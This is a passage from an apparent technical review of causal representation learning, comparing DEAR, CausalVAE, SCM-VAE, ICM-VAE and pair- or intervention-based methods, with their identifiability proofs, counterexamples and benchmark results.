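The weight on the labels is a further complication, because DEAR used 5 while the appendix gives 1,000 for the baselines. In the Gaussian example, a weight of 100 already made the mixing negligible. If the same holds for faces, the independent prior cannot explain much of the VAEs' trouble. The large weight may instead have damaged their generative models, as Shen and colleagues warn it can.

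### Fewer labels and less knowledge of the graph

With 10 percent of the labels, DEAR loses about four points on the CelebA task but still beats every baseline when the classifier has 100 examples. With 10,000 examples, it scores 80.9 percent, behind baselines that use all the labels (81.6 for the TCVAE and 83.8 for the ResNet-50 that learned the factor labels). In the robustness test, its average accuracy is also slightly below that of ordinary training (81.9 percent against 82.1), but its worst-group accuracy is 11 points higher.

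Shen and colleagues then reduced the labels to 0.1 percent for CelebA, or 162 faces, and 1 percent for Pendulum, or 67 pictures. They plot these results without giving exact figures. All the methods got worse, but DEAR still outperformed the VAEs. On the faces, with 0.1 to 1 percent of the labels, the β-VAE and TCVAE failed completely on the worst group because their classifiers relied almost entirely on whether the mouth was open. DEAR was not very sensitive to the label weight, and outperformed the baselines for weights between 0.1 and 10.

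Giving DEAR less information about the graph did even less harm. With a linear $f$ and 100 examples, its accuracy was 83.5 percent given the true graph, 83.7 given a supergraph and 82.8 given only an ordering. Worst-group accuracy fell from 76.1 percent with the true graph to 75.0 with the supergraph and 74.0 with the ordering. This fits the proof of Proposition 5, in which the labels rather than the arrows determine the latents.

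### Learning the arrows

Proposition 5 also covers the graph, and the graph results differ sharply between the two data sets. On Pendulum, Shen and colleagues supplied only an ordering, and the weights of all six arrows it allows started near zero. After 500 passes through the data, the two false arrows, from the pendulum to the light and between the two shadow variables, had weights close to zero. The other four nearly matched the weights DEAR learns when given the true graph. GraphVAE kept the false arrow from the pendulum to the light and missed the true one from the light to the shadow's position.

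CelebA has no simulator behind it, so the "true" graph is one that Shen and colleagues drew from common knowledge. Given this graph with some extra arrows, DEAR recovered the original after the researchers removed the arrows with the smallest weights. Given only an ordering of the six attributes, which allows 15 arrows, it discarded most of the false ones but put a large weight on an arrow from "young" to "gender".

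Shen and colleagues suggest that selection bias may be the reason. If women make up a larger share of the young celebrities in the collection than of the older ones, age predicts gender in the photographs without causing it. The ordering given to DEAR rules out an effect of gender on youth but allows the reverse, so DEAR accounts for the correlation with an arrow from youth to gender. Hidden common causes lead to the same kind of error. Staying up late, for example, could give someone both a puffy face and bags under the eyes. The extra Gaussian latents can encode such a cause, but the prior makes them independent of the causal latents, so they cannot account for the correlation.

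The user therefore has to know which correlations in the data are misleading and rule out such arrows in advance. The false arrow did little harm to prediction, but intervening on "young" in that model would also change the person's gender.

### Results from other groups

Fan and colleagues ran DEAR's public code while testing their own rival method, and got much worse results than Shen and colleagues had reported. On the same CelebA task, DEAR reached 61.0 percent with 100 examples and 68.5 percent with 10,000, instead of the reported 84.4 and 85.1. Fan and colleagues' method reached 81.0 and 81.5.

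The 68.5 percent figure is suspicious. A plain VAE and a β-VAE scored almost exactly the same and barely varied between runs, as they would if every classifier gave the same answer for every face. Shen and colleagues' VAE with labels had scored 79.9 on this task, so whatever went wrong was not specific to DEAR.

Their Pendulum result is harder to dismiss. The task was to tell whether the pendulum's angle and the light's angle were both above zero. With 100 examples and the same labels, DEAR scored 88.0 percent and the VAEs about 98 percent. However, Fan and colleagues gave those VAEs a prior that depends on the labels, so this does not show that an independent prior is good enough. The task also involves only the two causes, so a classifier never has to separate a cause from its effect.

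*CAUSAL3D* (2025), a benchmark of rendered scenes, tests DEAR, CausalVAE and ICM-VAE on images of a spring under a block and of a seesaw. The models captured some of the causal relations, such as the effect of the block's weight on the spring, but in some scenes they distorted the images and only partly separated the factors.

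## ICM-VAE: recovering causal mechanisms as well as factors

DEAR uses labels to train its encoder, then fits its prior to the encoder's latents. Other methods put the labels into the prior itself, as the iVAE does with its auxiliary variable. CausalVAE was the first of these, and SCM-VAE revised it. ICM-VAE added the aim that each latent should follow from its causes by the same rule as the factor it represents.

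### Three priors that use labels

In CausalVAE, the encoder takes a picture and its labels and returns one noise term per factor. A linear causal layer turns the noise into latents:

$$z=A^\top z+\epsilon=(I-A^\top)^{-1}\epsilon.$$

A second layer uses a mildly nonlinear function to recompute each latent from its direct causes, then passes the result to the decoder. The user intervenes by fixing a latent in this layer. The prior for latent $i$ is a Gaussian centred on label $i$, with variance 1 in the basic version.

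Yang and colleagues call their supervision weak because CausalVAE has to learn the graph, which it does mainly from the labels. Ten epochs of pretraining fit $A$ by predicting each label from the others, with a penalty on cycles. A user could therefore obtain the same arrows without any images.

The CausalVAE paper's own comparison suggests that the labels matter more than the causal layer. It used the maximal information coefficient, which runs from 0 to 100 percent, to measure how strongly the latents depended on the labels. On the Pendulum data set, CausalVAE scored 95.1 and a VAE with a label-dependent prior but no causal layer scored 93.8. On the Flow data set, the simpler model scored higher, at 75.5 against 72.1. CausalVAE trained without labels scored about 22 on both.

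In *SCM-VAE*, Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2022) objected that linear mechanisms are unrealistic, that CausalVAE's graph layer can find only a supergraph, and that the result depends on how $A$ is initialised. Their model takes the true graph as given. Each latent is a nonlinear function of its direct causes plus noise, and its prior depends on its own label and on the labels of its causes.

SCM-VAE's gains over CausalVAE were uneven. Because Pendulum and Flow come from simulators, Komanduri and colleagues could compare each edited picture with the correct one. When they intervened on the pendulum's angle, SCM-VAE's average error was 0.022, compared with 0.064 for CausalVAE with the true graph. On Flow, SCM-VAE was slightly better for two of the four factors and slightly worse for the other two. It also had higher information coefficients than CausalVAE on every data set, but the scores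 are not comparable, because SCM-VAE's latents were scored against labels combined through the graph and the baselines' against the labels alone.

ICM-VAE keeps the known graph but lets the causes rescale the noise as well as shift the result. It also conditions the prior for each latent on the latents of its causes instead of their labels.

| Method | How a latent arises | Graph | What its prior depends on |
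|---|---|---|---|
| CausalVAE | Linear in its causes, plus noise | Learned | Its own label |
| SCM-VAE | Nonlinear in its causes, plus noise | Given | Its own label and its causes' labels |
| ICM-VAE | Noise that the causes shift and rescale | Given | Its own label and its causes' latents |

In the first two priors, the latents are independent given the labels. They can still be dependent across pictures, because the labels are, so the conflict that Shen and colleagues proved for independent priors doesn't arise. Komanduri and colleagues present this conditional independence as a flaw that ICM-VAE corrects, but if a label gives the shadow's length exactly, knowing the pendulum's angle adds no information about it. A prior that also conditions on the causes could help when labels are noisy or missing, but the ICM-VAE experiments use a simulator's exact labels for every picture.

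### When factors match but mechanisms differ

Komanduri and colleagues define *causal mechanism permutation equivalence* between a true model and a learned one by three conditions:

1. Some reordering pairs each true factor with exactly one latent.
2. For each pair, the sufficient statistics given the direct causes agree up to a scaling coefficient, $T_i(z_i\mid z_{\mathrm{pa}_i})=D_{ij}\hat T_j(z_j\mid z_{\mathrm{pa}_j})$.
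3. The parameters of the two mechanisms agree in the same way, $\lambda_i(z_{\mathrm{pa}_i},u)=D_{ij}\hat\lambda_j(z_{\mathrm{pa}_j},u)$.

Here $z_{\mathrm{pa}_i}$ stands for the direct causes of factor $i$, and hats mark the learned model. The statistics and parameters have the same roles as in the iVAE's exponential family. A learned model that meets all three conditions is *causally disentangled*.

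The definition contains a small slip. The coefficients in its second and third conditions should be reciprocals, as they are in the proof. For example, suppose a factor is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance 1, and the latent is half the factor. The factor is then twice the latent, so the coefficient in the second condition is 2. The latent has mean $m/2$ and variance $1/4$, so its parameter, the mean divided by the variance, is $2m$. The factor's parameter is $m$, so the coefficient in the third condition is $1/2$.

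To show why the ordinary definition of disentanglement isn't enough, Komanduri and colleagues give a counterexample based on Pendulum. Each of four latents corresponds to the right factor. The true and learned models have the same graph and approximately the same joint distribution,

$$p(z_1)\,p(z_2)\,p(z_3\mid z_1,z_2)\,p(z_4\mid z_1,z_2),$$

but their structural equations differ. The learned model is therefore disentangled in the usual sense but not causally disentangled.

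The counterexample works only for some meanings of "mechanism". If a mechanism is a conditional distribution, as in the formal definition, then two models with the same graph and joint distribution must have the same mechanisms, because $p(z_3\mid z_1,z_2)=p(z_1,z_2,z_3)/p(z_1,z_2)$ wherever the causes can occur. The SCM-VAE paper similarly shows that if each latent is a one-to-one function of its label, the latents and the labels each factorise over the same graph, and the same functions convert one set of mechanisms into the other.

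Structural equations can still differ when the conditional distributions agree. Let $z_1$ and $\epsilon$ be independent standard Gaussians, and compare $z_2:=\epsilon$ with $z_2:=\mathrm{sign}(z_1)\,\epsilon$. In both models, $z_2$ is a standard Gaussian whatever the value of $z_1$. Suppose we observe $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0.5$. Had $z_1$ been $-1$, $z_2$ would have stayed at $0.5$ in the first model and become $-0.5$ in the second. The formal definition doesn't distinguish the two models because it compares only conditional distributions. Whether data can distinguish them is a question about the identifiability of counterfactuals.

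DEAR's latents could match the factors even when its prior had an arrow reversed, which made its mechanisms wrong. ICM-VAE avoids this problem by taking the true graph as an input.

### The structural causal flow

A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible functions that turns simple noise into a more complicated distribution while keeping the density easy to compute. ICM-VAE uses one to compute latents from noise, in causal order:

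$$z_i=\exp(a_i)\,\epsilon_i+b_i.$$

Two small neural networks compute $a_i$ and $b_i$ from the latents of the direct causes. For Pendulum, this gives

- angle: $z_1=\exp(a_1)\,\epsilon_1+b_1$, with $a_1$ and $b_1$ constant
- light: $z_2=\exp(a_2)\,\epsilon_2+b_2$, with $a_2$ and $b_2$ constant
- shadow length: $z_3=\exp(a_3(z_1,z_2))\,\epsilon_3+b_3(z_1,z_2)$
- shadow position: $z_4=\exp(a_4(z_1,z_2))\,\epsilon_4+b_4(z_1,z_2)$

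Suppose that for one angle and light position the networks return $\exp(a_3)=2$ and $b_3=12$. A noise value of 0.5 gives a length latent of 13. Subtracting 12 and dividing by 2 recovers the noise. If the light moves and the networks return $\exp(a_3)=1$ and $b_3=16$, the same noise gives 16.5, which is the model's counterfactual length. Since each latent depends only on its own noise and on earlier latents, the log-density of the latents is the log-density of the noise minus the sum of the $a_i$.

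This form removes DEAR's additive restriction. Since $b_3$ can be any function of both causes, the light's effect on the shadow's length can depend on the pendulum's angle.

Komanduri and colleagues describe their causal models as general and nonlinear, but the flow in their experiments is more restricted. Each latent is Gaussian given its causes, with mean $b_i$ and standard deviation $\exp(a_i)$, so the causes can change the distribution's location and spread but not its shape. Komanduri and colleagues note that other invertible functions would also work.

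In the original Pendulum images, there is no noise for $\epsilon_3$ to represent, yet an invertible flow requires $\epsilon_3$ to have some effect. The model can only approximate the shadow's formula by making $\exp(a_3)$ very small.

### The prior and the training objective

The prior uses a second flow, from labels to latents:

$$p(z\mid u)=\prod_i p(z_i\mid z_{\mathrm{pa}_i},u_i),\qquad \lambda_i(u_i;z_{\mathrm{pa}_i})=\exp(c_i)\,u_i+d_i.$$

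Here $u_i$ is the label for factor $i$, and two more networks compute $c_i$ and $d_i$ from the latents of its direct causes. For the shadow's length, the prior scales and shifts the length label by amounts that depend on the angle and the light.

One training step runs as follows. The encoder takes a picture and its labels and returns a distribution over the noise. The structural causal flow turns a noise sample into latents, and the decoder turns the latents into a picture. Training then maximises the reconstruction quality minus

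$$\beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\epsilon\mid x,u)\,\|\,p(\epsilon))+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x,u)\,\|\,p(z\mid u))\big].$$

The left-hand penalty keeps the noise close to a standard Gaussian, and the right-hand penalty keeps the latents close to the label prior. The weight $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training on Pendulum and Flow, and from 0 to 0.05 on a third data set, CausalCircuit.

The latents are an invertible function of the noise, so both penalties apply to the same randomness. CausalVAE has the same two penalties, which Yang and colleagues obtain by dropping an entropy term. They treat this term as constant because their encoder's noise has a fixed variance.

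### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the ICM-VAE paper extends the iVAE theorem to this prior. It considers two models that assign the same probabilities to pictures given labels, and makes four assumptions:

1. The characteristic function of the pixel noise is zero only on a set of measure zero, which makes it possible to strip the noise out.
2. The decoder is smooth and one-to-one, with a smooth inverse on the pictures it can produce.
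3. The sufficient statistics are smooth and invertible in the same sense.
4. The labels vary sufficiently, as in the iVAE theorem, so that $nk+1$ label settings make the matrix $L$ invertible. Each label and each cause must also affect $\lambda$ strongly enough, and no $\lambda_i$ may be zero.

The two models are then causal mechanism permutation equivalent, so the learned model is causally disentangled. The proof has five steps, and the first three follow the iVAE proof. They remove the pixel noise, derive $T(z)=A\hat T(\hat z)+c$ by comparing label settings, and show that $A$ is invertible. The fourth step shows that the same matrix links the parameters, $\hat\lambda=A^\top\lambda+\gamma$, and the fifth shows that $A$ only reorders and rescales.

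The fifth step has to rule out linear mixing, which required extra conditions in the iVAE proof. Komanduri and colleagues deal with it in a few lines. If the graph is fixed, they write, "we are done since the trivial permutation always holds". They add that because the decoder is invertible, each latent must be a one-to-one function of the corresponding factor. If the model learns the graph, they claim the same conclusion holds, up to a reordering that maps the learned graph onto the true one.

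### The graph or the labels?

Fixing the graph isn't enough to determine the order of the latents. In Pendulum, swapping the two causes or the two shadow variables leaves the graph unchanged, so there are four possible matchings. In CausalCircuit, one can swap the blue and green lights. Only the Flow graph has a single possible matching.

An invertible decoder doesn't rule out mixing either. If we replace the angle and light latents with $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_2-z_1)/\sqrt2$, the decoder can undo this rotation and remain invertible. Both shadow variables still depend on both causes, so the graph has the same four arrows.

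The link between label $i$ and latent $i$ rules out the rotation. Suppose the prior centres the angle and light latents on their own labels. With labels $(1,1)$, the first rotated latent has mean 1.41, and with labels $(1,-1)$ it has mean 0. The angle label is 1 in both cases, and it is the only label that ICM-VAE's prior lets the first latent depend on, so the rotated model doesn't fit. The same argument rules out a swap. Komanduri and colleagues say in their later survey that each factor can be identified because its own label is available.

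In the experiments, a constant $\sigma^2$ of 0.01 or 0.00001 sets the prior's variance. The pendulum's angle has no causes, so its Gaussian parameter $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ never changes. The matrix $L$ therefore has a row of zeros and isn't invertible, which breaks the fourth assumption. If only the mean counts as a statistic, five label settings might be enough for Pendulum instead of nine. But in that case the iVAE theorem leaves linear mixing unresolved, so again only the link between labels and latents can remove it.

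A small variance also turns the prior into a strong regression target. The divergence between two Gaussians includes the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, the objective multiplies the squared gap between a latent and its label-based target by 50, and with $\sigma^2=0.00001$ by 50,000, before applying the factor $\beta$. The SCM-VAE paper used a variance of 1, which gives a multiplier of 0.5. If the baselines kept that variance in the ICM-VAE comparison, the label signal was at least 100 times as strong for ICM-VAE. Komanduri and colleagues don't test the causal prior and the small variance separately.

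For CausalVAE's simpler prior, the link between labels and latents is enough for a complete argument. Yang and colleagues have a gap in their own proof, because equal log-densities give one equation for the sum over all latents, and they treat it as a separate equation for each latent. The gap can be closed when every prior is centred on its own label with variance 1. Subtracting the equations for two label settings $u$ and $u'$ then gives

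$$\sum_i (z_i-\hat z_i)(u'_i-u_i)=0.$$

Changing only the first label is enough to show that $z_1=\hat z_1$. The Pendulum labels can't change one at a time, but five label settings with four linearly independent differences are enough to show that $z_i=\hat z_i$ for every latent.

### Effects that absorb their causes

The same subtraction doesn't work for ICM-VAE, whose proof first goes wrong in its second step. The iVAE proof can compare label settings while holding the picture fixed because $\lambda$ depends only on the auxiliary variable. In ICM-VAE, $\lambda$ also depends on the causes, which are fixed along with the picture, so the matrices $L$ and $A$ and the vector $c$ can differ from picture to picture. If these coefficients change with every picture, the equation $T(z)=A\hat T(\hat z)+c$ hardly restricts the latents.

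Komanduri and colleagues compare their prior with those of temporal models, which condition each latent on values from the previous time step. In temporal models, one can vary the earlier values while keeping the current picture fixed, which isn't possible when causes and effects are in the same picture.

A rival model shows that the problem is real. Take any model that satisfies the theorem's assumptions for Pendulum and define a new length latent,

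$$\hat z_3=z_3+z_1,$$

leaving the other latents alone. The new decoder subtracts $\hat z_1$ from $\hat z_3$ before drawing the picture. The prior for the new latent has the same shape as before, with its mean raised by $\hat z_1$. This is allowed, because the mean may depend on the angle latent in any way. The graph hasn't changed, and the two models give every picture the same probability under every label setting. But the new latent mixes the shadow's length with the pendulum's angle. The theorem therefore fails as stated, even with the true graph, exact labels and each label tied to its own latent.

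The mixing would be hard to notice in most generated pictures. After an intervention on the angle, the model recomputes $\hat z_3$ with the new angle included, and the decoder subtracts that angle again, so the shadow is correct. The error shows when the intervention is on the shadow, because setting $\hat z_3$ to 3 gives a length latent of 3 when the angle latent is 0, but 2 when it is 1.

CausalVAE's prior rules this model out because the centre of the length latent can depend only on the length label. Letting one latent depend on another, as ICM-VAE's prior does, therefore weakens what the labels can guarantee. But nothing in the objective favours the mixed latent over the clean one, so a trained model may still learn clean latents.

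### Results on three data sets

Komanduri and colleagues tested ICM-VAE on Pendulum, Flow and CausalCircuit, each with four labelled factors. Flow, which Yang and colleagues built alongside Pendulum, shows a ball in a cup of water with a hole in its side. The ball's size and the original water level determine the water's height. The original level has no label, so it acts as the noise term for the height. The height and the position of the hole determine how the water flows out, with a little random noise in the strength of gravity. The dataset has about 8,000 pictures, 6,000 of them for training.

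CausalCircuit consists of rendered pictures of a robot arm above three buttons with coloured lights. The arm's position affects all three lights, and the blue and green lights also affect the red one. With no button pressed and the other two lights off, the red light's brightness averages 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and turning the blue light up to 0.8 raises that average to 0.68. The simulator draws the brightness from a beta distribution, which leans towards dark when the average is low and towards bright when it is high, so ICM-VAE's Gaussian mechanisms can only approximate it. Komanduri and colleagues kept only pictures in which the arm and the lights agreed with the causal graph, about 35,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. This selection probably makes the causal relations cleaner than in the full data.

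They scored the latents with DCI. Its disentanglement score (D) is high if each latent coordinate helps predict only one factor, and its completeness score (C) is high if the prediction of each factor depends on only one coordinate. The table gives the median scores from three training runs.

| Model | Pendulum D | Pendulum C | Flow D | Flow C | CausalCircuit D | CausalCircuit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
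| β-VAE, no labels | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.308 | 0.332 | 0.692 | 0.442 |
| iVAE | 0.483 | 0.385 | 0.730 | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.541 |
| CausalVAE | 0.885 | 0.539 | 0.819 | 0.522 | 0.886 | 0.625 |
| SCM-VAE | 0.764 | 0.475 | 0.854 | 0.483 | 0.867 | 0.652 |
| ICM-VAE | 0.997 | 0.882 | 0.988 | 0.598 | 0.982 | 0.689 |

ICM-VAE has the highest score in every column, and its disentanglement is nearly perfect on all three data sets. There were only three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied, but leads of 0.1 or more are unlikely to be luck. SCM-VAE did worse than CausalVAE on Pendulum and CausalCircuit, so nonlinear mechanisms with a given graph don't reliably help on their own.

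The low completeness on Flow looks worse than it is. Every model used four coordinates per factor, or 16 in all. Completeness is one minus the entropy of a factor's importance across coordinates, computed here with base-16 logarithms. If a factor depends equally on all four of its own coordinates and no others, its completeness is $1-\log_{16}4=0.5$. With three coordinates it is 0.60, close to ICM-VAE's score on Flow. A representation that separates the four factors perfectly can therefore score anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The high score on Pendulum means that each factor had a single coordinate carrying most of the information about it.

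Komanduri and colleagues leave out DCI's third score, the error in predicting factors from latents, because it was zero for every model on every data set. It is hard to believe that the latents of a β-VAE trained without labels predict continuous factors with exactly zero error, so this score was probably not working as intended.

The models were also compared on the interventional robustness score, Suter and colleagues' measure of stability. ICM-VAE scored highest on Pendulum, with 0.869 against 0.829 for SCM-VAE, and on Flow, with 0.893 against 0.811. On CausalCircuit every model, including the β-VAE, scored at least 0.98, so the score barely distinguishes them there.

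The edited pictures were consistent with the causal graph. When the researchers moved the robot arm to the blue or green button, the red light came on too. When they moved it to the red button, only the red light came on. Changing the shadow in Pendulum left the pendulum and the light where they were.

### Labels at test time

ICM-VAE's encoder, $q(\epsilon,z\mid x,u)$, takes the labels $u$ as an input. An encoder that ignored the picture and copied the labels would score well because its latents would be perfectly disentangled, and it could also reconstruct the pictures well. In Pendulum, the four labels determine the whole scene, so the objective does not reward such an encoder for using the pixels.

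The paper doesn't mention withholding labels at test time. An evaluation script for ICM-VAE on Flow calls the model with each test picture and its true labels, then computes DCI from the 16 latent values it returns. The model also needs labels to compute its prior, so this call alone doesn't prove that the encoder uses them. But if the encoder does use the labels, as the paper describes, the near-perfect scores measure how well ICM-VAE arranges information it was given rather than how well it finds the factors in a new picture. A fairer test would hide the labels and score the latents again. DEAR's encoder takes only the picture, so its results don't have this problem.

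The iVAE also feeds its auxiliary variable to both the encoder and the prior. *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE* addresses a related failure, in which the encoder's output follows the prior, so the latents contain no information about the picture beyond what the auxiliary variable provides.

Missing labels also cause problems in training, because without a length label ICM-VAE can't compute the encoder's input or the prior for the length latent. Komanduri and colleagues name partially observed labels and learning the graph as future work. Fan and colleagues also built a VAE around causal flows, but they relaxed a different requirement by putting no constraints on the graph. One way to handle a missing label would be to average over its possible values. The prior's dependence on the causes would then be useful, because the angle and the light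 would help to predict the unlabelled length.

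## Before-and-after pairs and interventions in place of labels

DEAR and ICM-VAE both use labels to tie each latent to a factor. When labels are unavailable, perhaps because nobody knows in advance what the factors are, a model can instead learn from pairs of images from before and after a change, or from batches of images collected under different interventions. Neither kind of data includes labels for the factors, so the model can at best recover them in an arbitrary order, each on an arbitrary scale.

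### Pairs that share some factors

Shu and colleagues' match pairing requires someone to record which factors two pictures share. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) drops this requirement. Its model draws all the factors independently and renders a first picture. It then picks $k$ factors at random, redraws them and renders a second picture. The learner sees both pictures but is not told which factors changed.

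If the factors are continuous, the decoder is smooth and invertible, and $k$ is fixed and known, any model that matches the distribution of pairs recovers each factor up to reordering and an invertible transformation. The theorem also requires that, for every factor, two possible sets of shared factors overlap in that factor alone. This excludes some easy cases, such as four factors with one change per pair, where any two sets of three shared factors overlap in at least two. Intersecting more than two sets would probably remove the restriction. In the experiments, sparser changes made the problem easier.

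The method needs independent factors because redrawing some factors while holding the rest fixed (a latent traversal) matches a real before-and-after pair only when no factor causes another.

In practice $k$ varies and is unknown, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it for each pair. Their method encodes both pictures and measures how far the two encodings of each latent diverge. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, averages the two encodings of each latent whose divergence is below it, and decodes both pictures. Träuble and colleagues trained their pair-based models this way.

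Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five data sets, one of which contains real pictures of a robot arm, and compared them with 9,000 models trained without supervision. The models trained on pairs had consistently better disentanglement, and were competitive even with the best unsupervised models chosen using labels. Reconstruction loss on the pairs was also a usable guide to which models had succeeded, so models could be selected without labels. However, partial information could do harm. An older method that was given information about only one changed factor did worse when others had changed too, because it treated them as unchanged.

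### Before and after an unknown intervention

Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning*, extended the idea to factors that cause one another. Their pairs arise as follows:

1. Draw the noise terms, compute the factors from the structural causal model and render the first picture.
2. Choose one factor at random, or none. Replace its mechanism with one that ignores its causes, and draw a new value.
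3. Keep the noise terms of all the other factors, recompute everything downstream and render the second picture.

Komanduri and colleagues describe such pairs as counterfactual data because both pictures have the same noise values. In the earlier Gaussian example, $\xi_2:=0.8\,\xi_1+0.6\,\epsilon$, setting the cause to 0 changes the factors from $(1,\,1.4)$ to $(0,\,0.6)$, while setting the effect to 0.5 changes them to $(1,\,0.5)$. The learner does not observe these numbers or which factor the intervention targeted.

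The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Every intervention is perfect, meaning that it cuts the target off from its causes. Each factor has some chance of being the target, and some pairs involve no intervention.
- Factors and noise terms are real numbers, and each mechanism is smooth and invertible in its noise, so the factors determine the noise.
- The decoder is smooth and invertible on the pictures it can produce.
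- Every arrow in the graph leaves a trace in the statistical dependence between factors.

If two such models produce the same distribution of pairs, their factors, graphs and mechanisms are the same up to relabelling the factors and applying an invertible function to each. The learner doesn't need labels, the graph or a record of the intervention targets.

### Why perfect interventions separate the factors

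The proof compares two models that fit the pairs equally well. Some function $\varphi$ converts the first model's latents for a picture into the second model's.

1. The pairs are a mixture with one component per target. With $n$ factors, a pair consists of $2n$ numbers, but an intervention on one factor adds only one new number to the original $n$. Each target therefore confines the pairs to its own surface of dimension $n+1$, and these surfaces overlap with probability zero. Since $\varphi$ has to map surfaces to surfaces, it matches each target in one model to a target in the other.
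2. A perfect intervention makes the target's new value independent of the whole first picture. This must hold in both models. On the real line, only two smooth maps turn one given distribution into another: one preserves the order of the values and the other reverses it. A map cannot switch smoothly between the two as the other factors vary, so $\varphi$ must change each factor separately.
3. Intervening on one factor changes another exactly when the first is upstream of the second. The two graphs therefore agree on what is upstream of what, and comparing the mechanisms then picks out the direct causes.

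The second step rules out the noise terms as latents. In the Gaussian example, a rival model could have latents $\xi_1$ and $\epsilon$, with no arrow between them. If interventions on the effect draw $\xi_2$ from a standard Gaussian, the rival's second latent becomes $(\xi_2-0.8\,\xi_1)/0.6$, which has mean $-1.33$ when $\xi_1=1$ and $+1.33$ when $\xi_1=-1$. Its new value depends on the cause, which can't happen under a perfect intervention, so the rival doesn't fit.

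Brehmer and colleagues also show that identification can fail if an intervened variable may still depend on its causes. One can then replace $z_2$ with $z_1+z_2$ and adjust the mechanisms so that the model fits the data equally well. The same kind of alternative model undermines the ICM-VAE theorem, where the latent variable for the shadow's length also included the pendulum's angle. They consider perfect interventions "arguably the biggest mismatch" between their assumptions and many real systems.

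Another counterexample uses angles that run around a full circle. The second angle equals the first plus noise, and interventions redraw the second uniformly. Subtracting any angle from a uniformly random one leaves it uniformly random, so a model with no arrow between the latents fits just as well. The theorem covers intervals, including Pendulum's restricted angles, but not a factor with several dimensions, such as a position in the plane treated as one variable, because rotations can preserve its distribution.

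### Learning without an explicit graph

A VAE with an explicit graph in its prior can learn from these pairs, but Brehmer and colleagues found that training often converged to a graph with wrong arrows. It is hard to learn either the graph or the factors first. Their implicit latent causal model avoids searching over graphs.

Its latents are noise encodings, the noise values that would have produced the current factors under the original mechanisms. In the Gaussian example, $(1,\,1.4)$ has encodings $(1,\,1)$. Setting the cause to 0 changes them to $(0,\,1)$, and setting the effect to 0.5 changes them to $(1,\,-0.5)$. Only the target's encoding changes, even when the intervention alters several factors. The model can therefore identify the likely target as the latent that changed most, and it gives each of the other latents the same value before and after the intervention.

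Additional networks turn the noise encodings into factors. They learn through the prior, which requires a target's new value to be independent of the earlier noise. Training went much better when the encoder and decoder were first trained with a simplified prior, before these networks were added. After training, one can find the graph by checking which of the networks' inputs affect which factors, or by running a separate graph-learning program on the recovered factors and inferred targets.

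Brehmer and colleagues built CausalCircuit, the robot arm with three lights that ICM-VAE's developers later used, for their experiments. They also used a synthetic dataset with two factors and Causal3DIdent, which has rendered objects with three factors and, in their version, six different graphs. They mainly compared their model with one that used the same pairs but assumed the factors were independent. Graph error is the number of changes needed to turn the learned graph into the true one.

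| Data set | Model | DCI disentanglement | Targets identified | Graph errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | Implicit causal model | 0.99 | 96% | 0 |
| Two factors | Independent factors | 0.35 | 96% | 1 |
| Causal3DIdent | Implicit causal model | 0.99 | 98% | 0 |
| Causal3DIdent | Independent factors | 0.82 | 98% | 1.67 |
| CausalCircuit | Implicit causal model | 0.97 | 100% | 0 |
| CausalCircuit | Independent factors | 0.34 | 100% | 5 |

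The model with independent factors found every intervention target in CausalCircuit but scored only 0.34 on disentanglement. It probably learned something close to the noise terms, which are enough to find the target but are not the factors. Its graph was no closer to the true graph than an empty one, which would miss all five arrows.

In the trained causal model, changing only the arm's latent moved the arm and left the lights unchanged. Intervening on that latent also switched on the lights the arm touched, and these could affect other lights.

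The success depended on the assumptions, and the model had trouble separating the lights when they could only be on or off. In synthetic tests with linear mechanisms, it worked reliably up to about ten factors and then got worse. Brehmer and colleagues hope to learn from videos of someone handling objects, but two video frames rarely share exactly the same noise. In an earlier version of the work, they added small random shifts to the factors that should have been generated from the original noise. The theorem doesn't cover such pairs, but the models still scored at least 0.98 and found the right graph in five of the six Causal3DIdent variants.

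### Batches instead of pairs

Exact pairs are hard to get outside a simulator. It is often easier to collect separate batches of observations, called environments, one under normal conditions and the others under various interventions, without matching individual observations across batches. For example, a biologist can measure thousands of cells with a gene switched off, but can't measure the same cell with the gene on and off at the same moment.

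The useful signal is the ratio between the densities of two environments. Suppose environment $k$ changes only the mechanism of factor $i$, from $p_i$ to $q_i$. All the other mechanisms cancel, and so does the decoder's stretching of space, as in the iVAE proof. What remains is

$$\log\frac{p^{(k)}(x)}{p^{(0)}(x)}=\log\frac{q_i(z_i\mid z_{\mathrm{pa}_i})}{p_i(z_i\mid z_{\mathrm{pa}_i})}.$$

A classifier that distinguishes the two batches can estimate the left-hand side from pixels. The right-hand side depends only on the target and its direct causes, so for a factor without causes, such as the light in Pendulum, the ratio depends on that factor alone.

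If a factor has causes, the density ratio between interventional and observational data depends on those causes as well as on the factor. In the Gaussian example, an intervention that draws the effect from a standard Gaussian gives a log-ratio of $-\tfrac12\xi_2^2+(\xi_2-0.8\,\xi_1)^2/0.72$ plus a constant, which involves both factors. A second perfect intervention on the same factor removes the dependence on the cause. If it draws the effect from a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, the log-ratio of the first interventional batch to the second is $2-2\xi_2$, which involves only the effect.

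The number of interventions required depends on each theorem's other assumptions. Squires and colleagues (2023) showed that with linear mechanisms and a linear decoder, one perfect intervention per factor is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) kept the linear mechanisms but allowed a general nonlinear decoder. In both cases, the factors are identifiable up to order and scale. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) allowed both mechanisms and decoders to be nonlinear, but their result requires two different perfect interventions on each factor and knowledge of which two environments share a target.

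Knowing which environments share a target is a stronger requirement than it looks. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for single-factor interventions, it is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, up to relabelling.

### What soft interventions leave mixed

Soft interventions leave the target dependent on its causes. They are common in genomics, where a treatment may reduce a gene's activity without stopping other genes from regulating it. A factor learned from soft interventions can remain mixed with some of its causes.

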